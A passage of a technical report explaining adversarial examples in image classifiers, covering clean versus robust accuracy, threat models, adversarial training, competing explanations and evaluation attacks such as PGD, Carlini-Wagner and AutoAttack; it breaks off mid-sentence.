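# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: how robust accuracy is measured, and what it costs in ordinary accuracy

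## Background: classifiers, small changes and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The best-studied cases are photographs. A network that correctly labels a picture of a pig may label it an airliner after pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first reported the effect in large image networks in 2013, and thousands of papers have since proposed ways to make such images or train models that withstand them.

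Researchers measure a model's accuracy in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every change an attacker is allowed to make.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, each a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most the format can hold). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes data files in which a picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high takes up 3,072 values, 1,024 for each colour. People who work on attacks usually divide the values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and the smallest step an ordinary image file can record is 1/255.

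A classifier is a function from that list to a label. Here x is the image, y is its correct label, and C(x) is the label the classifier gives. A neural network computes a score for each possible label, and C(x) is the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the image and on the network's weights, θ, a very long list of adjustable numbers.

Training adjusts those weights to reduce a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is small when the network scores the correct label well above the others and large when it doesn't. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

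Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that an attack uses the same calculus as training. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to try to raise the loss. The gradient is now taken with respect to the image and consists of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. The attacker uses these numbers to decide which values to brighten and which to darken.

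*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show how invisible changes can add up to a large effect. In the simplest case, a classifier's score is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If m is the average size of a weight, moving every input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε × m × n. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the increase is about 96m. If the directions are chosen at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by less than 2m when the weights are all of similar size. The chosen directions therefore have about 55 times the effect of random ones, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

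This is also why random noise makes a poor test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it immediately.

### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the changes the attacker may make, and what the attacker knows. Without one, a claim of robustness can't be tested. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a pig with one of an airliner, and the classifier would be correct to label it an airliner.

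An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Researchers normally report robust accuracy against untargeted attacks, which are harder to resist because the attacker has more ways to succeed.

The change, δ, is a list of 3,072 differences between the altered picture and the original. A perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of δ, as measured by a stated norm. Two norms are used most often.

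- The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of δ: square all the differences, add them, take the square root.

The most common budget for small images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A red value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The budget is much less restrictive for the whole picture, because all 3,072 values may change at once and independently. Each value has up to 17 possible whole-number settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255), so there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted pictures (a number with 3,780 digits), too many to check one by one.

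The usual ℓ2 budget for the same images is 0.5, and it allows a different set of pictures. Changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of little more than two levels out of 255 per value if the change is spread evenly, but a shift of 127 levels if it is all in a single value, which is far over the ℓ∞ budget. Neither set contains the other, so a robust accuracy of 60% under one budget can't be ranked against 60% under the other.

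Both budgets rest on the assumption that no permitted change alters what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses values of ε that the literature has settled on for this reason. The assumption is plausible at 8/255 but less so as ε grows, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into one that a person would also call a dog.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, weights, gradients and the details of any defence. Black-box attackers know less, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sorts their attacks into three kinds. A score-based attack queries the model and uses the probabilities it assigns to the labels. A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label for each query. A transfer-based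 attack doesn't need to query the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and attacks that instead, because adversarial examples for one network tend to work on another.

White-box testing is the norm in research, even though real attackers often know less. Carlini and colleagues defend the practice with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that truly withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands those with partial knowledge, but the reverse doesn't hold.

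Real attackers have no reason to respect an ℓ∞ limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited". They still defend using it because it is precise, and because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. But high robust accuracy at 8/255 is no evidence that a model can withstand other attacks, such as stickers on road signs.

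### The two accuracies defined

Take a test set of N images, x₁ to x_N, with correct labels y₁ to y_N, and let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows. Let 1(…) equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

clean accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1( C(xᵢ) = yᵢ )

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1( C(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ )

Most of the subject's difficulty comes from the words "for every" in the second line, which mean that an image counts only if no permitted change leads to a wrong label.

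Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy if Δ includes the zero change, as it does under any norm budget. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly for every δ in Δ, including δ = 0, so it also counts towards clean accuracy. An image that the model misclassifies when unaltered counts as an error in both measures, without any attack.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Proof-based methods give a lower bound, the share of images for which they can prove that no permitted change causes an error. A later section covers the attacks, chiefly projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks.

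Robust accuracy is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which Dong and colleagues compute over only the images the model classifies correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 4,000 of those 9,000. The model's measured robust accuracy is 5,000 out of 10,000, or 50%, and the attack success rate is 4,000 out of 9,000, or about 44%.

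Some papers fix no budget and instead report the size of the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over images. This distance is a valid measure, but the scores people compare across models today are nearly always accuracies at a fixed ε.

### The three test sets

Almost all the results below come from three collections of labelled photographs. The table uses the budgets that Croce and colleagues adopted for their public leaderboard.

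| Test set | Classes | Training images | Images used for testing | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 8/255; ℓ2: 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞: 8/255 |
| ImageNet (2012 version) | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | ℓ∞: 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 contains the 32-by-32 pictures already described, in ten broad classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in finer classes, so a model has to tell an otter from a beaver. Each of its classes has only 500 training examples.

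ImageNet is much larger. The version in the table comes from an annual recognition contest, and Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how it was built in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds, and under the definitions above, mistaking one terrier breed for another lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a terrier for a bus. The organisers keep the labels of the official 100,000 test images secret, and most publications report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Strong attacks are slow, so Croce and colleagues use a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images. At that size, a score near 50% has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 percentage points, so a smaller difference between two models may come from the choice of images.

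The limit on how much each pixel may change, ε, is half as large for ImageNet as for the CIFAR sets, but ImageNet pictures have roughly a hundred times as many pixels. Small changes add up across pixels, so the smaller ε doesn't make ImageNet the easier test.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the average loss on unaltered images small. That objective doesn't include an attacker, so there is little reason to expect the resulting model (called a standard model below) to resist one.

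Adversarial training puts the attacker in. The usual formulation is the one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out:

min over θ of E( max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner part of the formula is the largest loss that any permitted change to an image x with label y can cause. Finding that change is the problem of attacking the network. E is the average over images and their labels, and the outer part is the choice of weights that makes this average worst-case loss as small as possible. If the loss could be brought close to zero, no permitted attack would succeed, whichever method the attacker used.

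In practice, a training program takes a small batch of images, attacks each one using the current weights, and updates the weights on the attacked versions with the labels unchanged. It then has to compute new attacks for the next batch because the weights have changed. The guarantee weakens at this point because each attack takes only a few gradient steps and never finds the true maximum.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each step of the inner attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as the weight update itself. Training against a K-step attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. For one CIFAR-10 network and a seven-step attack, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report a training time of 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 minutes for ordinary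 training.

The same comparison raises two questions that the rest of this report addresses. The standard model classified 95.01% of clean test images correctly, but none under a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained model scored 87.25% on clean images and 45.84% under that attack, or 45.29% when Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps. A better attack might have lowered the score further, so the first question is how far a robust-accuracy score can be trusted. The second is whether the loss of nearly eight points of clean accuracy is unavoidable in a robust model, or whether it reflects the training methods, network sizes and quantities of data available in 2019.

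## The first demonstrations in large image networks

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research to 2004 and 2005, when two groups showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells the words that most strongly indicate spam or adds words typical of legitimate mail, and the message stays readable.

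In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files, reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. Nonlinear classifiers seemed safer for a while because that attack was suited to linear ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented a better attack the same year, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online since 2017). Their program computes the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in the direction that makes it look more harmless, and repeats this without going beyond a fixed distance from the original.

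Biggio and colleagues evaded malicious-PDF classifiers by adding keywords to the files, because an attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker could only query the classifier and had to train a substitute on 100 files. They also altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7.

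Gradient attacks, distance limits and substitute models all came from earlier security research. The demonstrations at the end of 2013 differed in the size of the networks and in how little the images had to change to be misclassified.

### The ostrich pictures

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were studying what deep networks learn, rather than security. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but they could hardly see any difference.

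For an image x and a wrong label l of the attacker's choosing, the problem is to find the change r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The last condition (the "box") keeps the result a valid picture. The condition on the label is awkward because a label either flips or doesn't, which gives a search program no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore moved it into the quantity they were minimising:

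minimise c × |r| + L(θ, x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The loss L is now small when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong label l. The number c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. If c is too high, the best solution is the unchanged picture, and if it is too low, the change is larger than necessary, so the program tries several values. For each one it runs L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The result is only approximately the smallest change, because a network's loss can have many separate low points.

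The main target was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues showed randomly chosen photographs that it labelled correctly next to altered copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If this is the root-mean-square measure used in their other experiments, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it comes to about 1.7 levels out of 255. They also altered pictures of cars so that a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights no longer recognised them. They reported success on every picture they tried, in every network.

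Whether a change to an image makes a classifier fail depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared random and deliberate changes on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, where guessing would get about 10%. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size brought a linear classifier and a small neural network down to 0% accuracy.

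### Transfer between networks

The altered digits also fooled networks that Szegedy and colleagues hadn't used to make them. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. The table shows the share of altered test images that each network misclassified.

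| Images altered to fool | Average size of change | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| A, change enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, change enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, change enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools network A has little effect on network C. Enlarging that change by about 60% makes C misclassify 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This is strong evidence that the weakness isn't an accident of one training run.

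Some of the other transfer figures overstate how well the adversarial images transfer, because they include mistakes the target would have made anyway. One linear classifier, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, misclassified 22.7% of the images made to fool another linear classifier, but it also misclassified 21% of the unaltered training images.

To explain adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they are like the rational numbers, so rare that a random draw never hits one, yet so densely scattered that there is one next to every picture. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers could enlarge a change in its input. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They pointed out that small enough limits would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't prove that they exist.

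### The linear explanation

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were too linear, nearly the opposite of the accepted view. Their argument rests on the εmn formula from the background section, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Because the effect grows with n, it is much larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has n = 150,528 values. An adversarial change with ε = 0.007 moves a linear score by about 1,050m, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by less than 3m.

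A deep network has no single list of weights, but the gradient of its loss plays the same part for small changes. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is zero). The method needs one gradient calculation per picture, while L-BFGS needs many. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.007 to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, labelled the result a gibbon. On GoogLeNet's input scale, that ε is about the smallest change in a pixel value that an ordinary image file can record.

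The method also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network (a type of neural network that was then among the best on this test) got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong. These values of ε are much larger than the one used for the panda image. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled, so their ε of 0.1 can't be compared directly with the 8/255 used today.

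If the linear account is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of scattered points. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving a digit along the attack direction, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Broad regions would also help to explain transfer, since two networks trained on the same task would learn similar weights and share many of the directions that cause errors. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. These results are decent support for the linear account, though Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that it didn't explain all of the shared mistakes.

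### The first adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method took little computation, which made it practical to train on attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this on a small digit network with the slow L-BFGS search, and had brought its error on clean images below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the maxout network by giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on newly generated fast-gradient-sign versions of them. Its error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

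There was no sign yet of a loss in clean accuracy. The original maxout network's clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on 50 machines, and replaced half of the 32 images in each machine's batch with attacked versions. The attack took a single step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 levels out of 255, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size.

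The table shows accuracy when each pixel value may change by up to 8 levels. The multi-step attacks take ten steps of one level each.

| Test images | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps away from the correct label | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

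(Kurakin and colleagues measured the two multi-step rows slightly earlier in training, when the clean accuracies were 78.3% and 77.4%.)

Adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack by 47 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Under the strongest attack in the table, it gained only about one point. Because the network had hardly any real robustness, the small loss of clean accuracy is very little evidence of how much a robust network would lose. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but they got no robustness from it and couldn't avoid a significant loss of clean accuracy. Multi-step adversarial training didn't reach ImageNet until *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) described a run with 53 machines.

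They attributed the 0.8-point loss to regularisation. On a small data set like MNIST, a network tends to memorise its training images, and making the task harder improves its accuracy on new images. ImageNet networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so a harder task hurt more than it helped. A deeper version of the network lost slightly less accuracy, falling from 78.7% to 78.1%.

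The table also shows the limits of a demonstration as evidence. A successful attack proves that the network mislabels the altered picture, since anyone can run the network on it and check. The early papers therefore established that adversarial examples exist in large networks, that one gradient calculation often finds them, and that many of them transfer. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a network is robust, because another attack may succeed at the same ε, as one did here. The 17.9% error on digits is weak evidence for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues later broke models of this kind with multi-step attacks, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) recall in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Readers of the early papers also could not rank one model against another, because the budgets, the attacks and even the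 pixel scaling differed between experiments.

When Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method, it scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on attacked ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the test was flawed. They called the effect label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable step, and the network learns to identify the label from the pattern this step leaves in the image. They found that the effect vanished with attacks that don't use the correct label, and recommended those for testing.

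That explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never uses the correct label. According to the paper, one-step training can change the loss around each image so that a step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it. The network has then learned to make the attack ineffective, an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking.

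Kurakin and colleagues also found that the attacks most effective against their own target transferred least well to other networks. At a perturbation size of 16 levels, 56% of the successful one-step examples made for one Inception v3 network also fooled a second copy trained from a different random start. The multi-step attack towards the least likely label fooled its own target more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of its successful examples fooled the second copy. They suggested that multi-step attacks overfit to the weights of one network. An attacker without access to the target might therefore do better with the one-step method.

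### What later work made of the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the formula εmn does not show that larger pictures make a classifier more vulnerable, because it leaves out the size of the original score. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, that score also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the change and the score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. The ℓ2 change needed to fool it on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also constructed two classes of pictures on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to flip the label visibly turns one class into the other.

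They proposed that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data. This can happen along directions in which the training images hardly vary, so the tilt does not reduce ordinary accuracy.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the linear argument but corrected the rate of growth. Engineers normally start training with weights of typical size m ≈ 1/√n, which keeps the scores at a similar size for any number of inputs n. The change in the score, εmn, is then about ε√n. With a score of around 1 and ε = 8/255, the change is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12 for the larger photograph above.

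I think the two results are compatible. With random starting weights, the positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel, so the attack's effect grows faster with picture size than the score does. In Tanay and Griffin's digit classifier, the weights follow the shapes of the digits, and the score grows as fast as the attack's effect. Trained networks presumably lie in between. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, vulnerability still grew with picture size after both ordinary and adversarial training, but this growth faded under strong regularisation. They also found that training on after the training loss had reached its minimum could still improve clean accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

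There are now proofs that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights. Bubeck and colleagues studied networks with two layers and n inputs, where the input has length √n. The output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n. A single gradient step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output, and that step is only about 1/√n of the input's length. They describe this as a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers, but neither proof covers trained networks.

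A direct test on trained networks gave evidence against the linearity explanation. Most image networks are piecewise linear, which means they are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed exactly where the straight line from an image to its adversarial copy crosses between regions. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. This could still fit the explanation if the gradients were similar across regions, but the gradient at the original image differed from those along the line by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so the robust models were more linear.

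This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage that attacks did. The individual gradient entries may vary a great deal along the path while their combined effect on the loss stays fairly predictable. The fast gradient sign method requires only that the combined effect be predictable, so its success is weaker evidence for the linear explanation than it first seemed.

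Adversarial examples still have no agreed explanation, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) acknowledge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the target feature. The arithmetic is much like that of εmn, with features in place of pixels. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In a real ImageNet network, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure.

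Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to predict the best attack. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features came to overlap in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

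If superposition is a large part of the cause, making a network more robust should lower its ordinary accuracy. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network of a given size can represent more features when they overlap, so removing the overlap leaves less capacity for ordinary accuracy. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes instead that adversarial training first discards features that predict the label but don't survive small changes, which leaves fewer features to store and so less need for overlap.

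## Measuring robust accuracy by attack

Published robust accuracies are estimates because computing the exact value is infeasible for networks of useful size. A weak attack makes the estimate too high.

### Upper and lower bounds

Image networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass their input on when it is positive and output 0 otherwise. For any fixed pattern of which units pass their input on and which output 0, the whole network is linear, and ordinary software can quickly check whether any change within an ℓ∞ budget flips the label. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns to check, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

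In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the problem is NP-hard, or at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem, even for a network with one layer and one output, so the difficulty doesn't depend on depth.

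These results concern the worst case, and good software can avoid checking most of the patterns. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that lets a trial solution break the ReLU rule for some units, repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when necessary. They used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Image classifiers are far larger, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that even modestly sized networks were often too large for general proof methods.

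Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound, called certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can be below the true value because a proof method may fail on an image on which the classifier is robust.

The robust accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits has been bounded by both attack and proof. Its published robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was 96.38%. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used stronger attacks and got 93.96%, while a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. The true figure must lie between these two, so the published one was at least 2.4 points too high.

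### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack within a fixed budget. It works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255 and a step size α of 2 levels:

1. Start from a random point within the budget. A red value of 100 might start at 103.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The red value goes to 105 or 101.
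3. Project the result back into the permitted set. Under ℓ∞ this is just clipping: a red value above 108 becomes 108, one below 92 becomes 92, and nothing may leave the range from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from new random points if there is time, and count the image as lost if any run produces a wrong label.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and xᵗ for the image after t steps:

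xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α × sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

For an ℓ2 budget, each step of the attack usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to that length. Apart from the random start, PGD is nearly the same as the multi-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues had used on ImageNet.

Both the number of steps and the number of restarts affect the score. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that scored 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. For their MNIST model, with ε = 0.3, they varied both settings:

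| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Restarts help because the loss around an image has many separate peaks, and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones.

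The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model. Its published robust accuracy was 47.04%, and the best gradient attack Croce and Hein tried lowered it to 44.28%. For a model from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, which looks like convergence. An outside tester then added 1,000 restarts and got 52.9% on 1,000 images. An attack can level off because it is stuck, so leveling off is weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

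### Searching for the smallest change

PGD takes the budget as given and looks for any wrong label inside it. The other family of attacks looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, as the L-BFGS search behind the ostrich pictures did. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rebuilt that search and made it much stronger. Their ℓ2 attack solves:

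minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

Zᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for label i, and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. f is how far the target label's logit is below the highest logit, and it reaches 0 when the two are equal.

Earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the standard training loss, in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and rated cross-entropy the worst. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about ½ near the adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later, when the search should have been making the change smaller.

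Carlini and Wagner also had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping can disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from step to step, so they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searched over w. To choose c, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target label, compared with twenty for a short PGD run.

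For this effort, the attacker gets a distance for every image. Dong and colleagues point out that these distances give the accuracy at every budget at once. If four images are first misclassified at distances of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the model scores 75% at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 1. A fixed-budget attack has to search over ε to produce the same curve, but it takes less computation when only one budget matters, because it can stop at the first wrong label. Both kinds of attack can miss adversarial examples, so the distance found is an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and the share of images that survive a fixed-budget attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

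### Inside AutoAttack

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

| Attack | What it searches for | Effort per image | Furthest behind the best attack |
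|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within the budget | 100 steps | 89 points |
| APGD with targeted logit ratio | Nine chosen wrong labels, within the budget | 9 × 100 steps | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest change to each of nine labels | 9 × 100 steps | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Any wrong label, without gradients | 5,000 queries | about 70 points |

The last column compares each attack with the most successful single attack on the same model. It gives the largest amount by which the attack's score was higher on any model in the main comparison. Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one model, which is why it makes sense to run them together.

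APGD (Auto-PGD) begins with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Every move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement, to keep the search from swinging back and forth while the steps are large.

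**The loss.** Cross-entropy starts by turning the scores z into probabilities:

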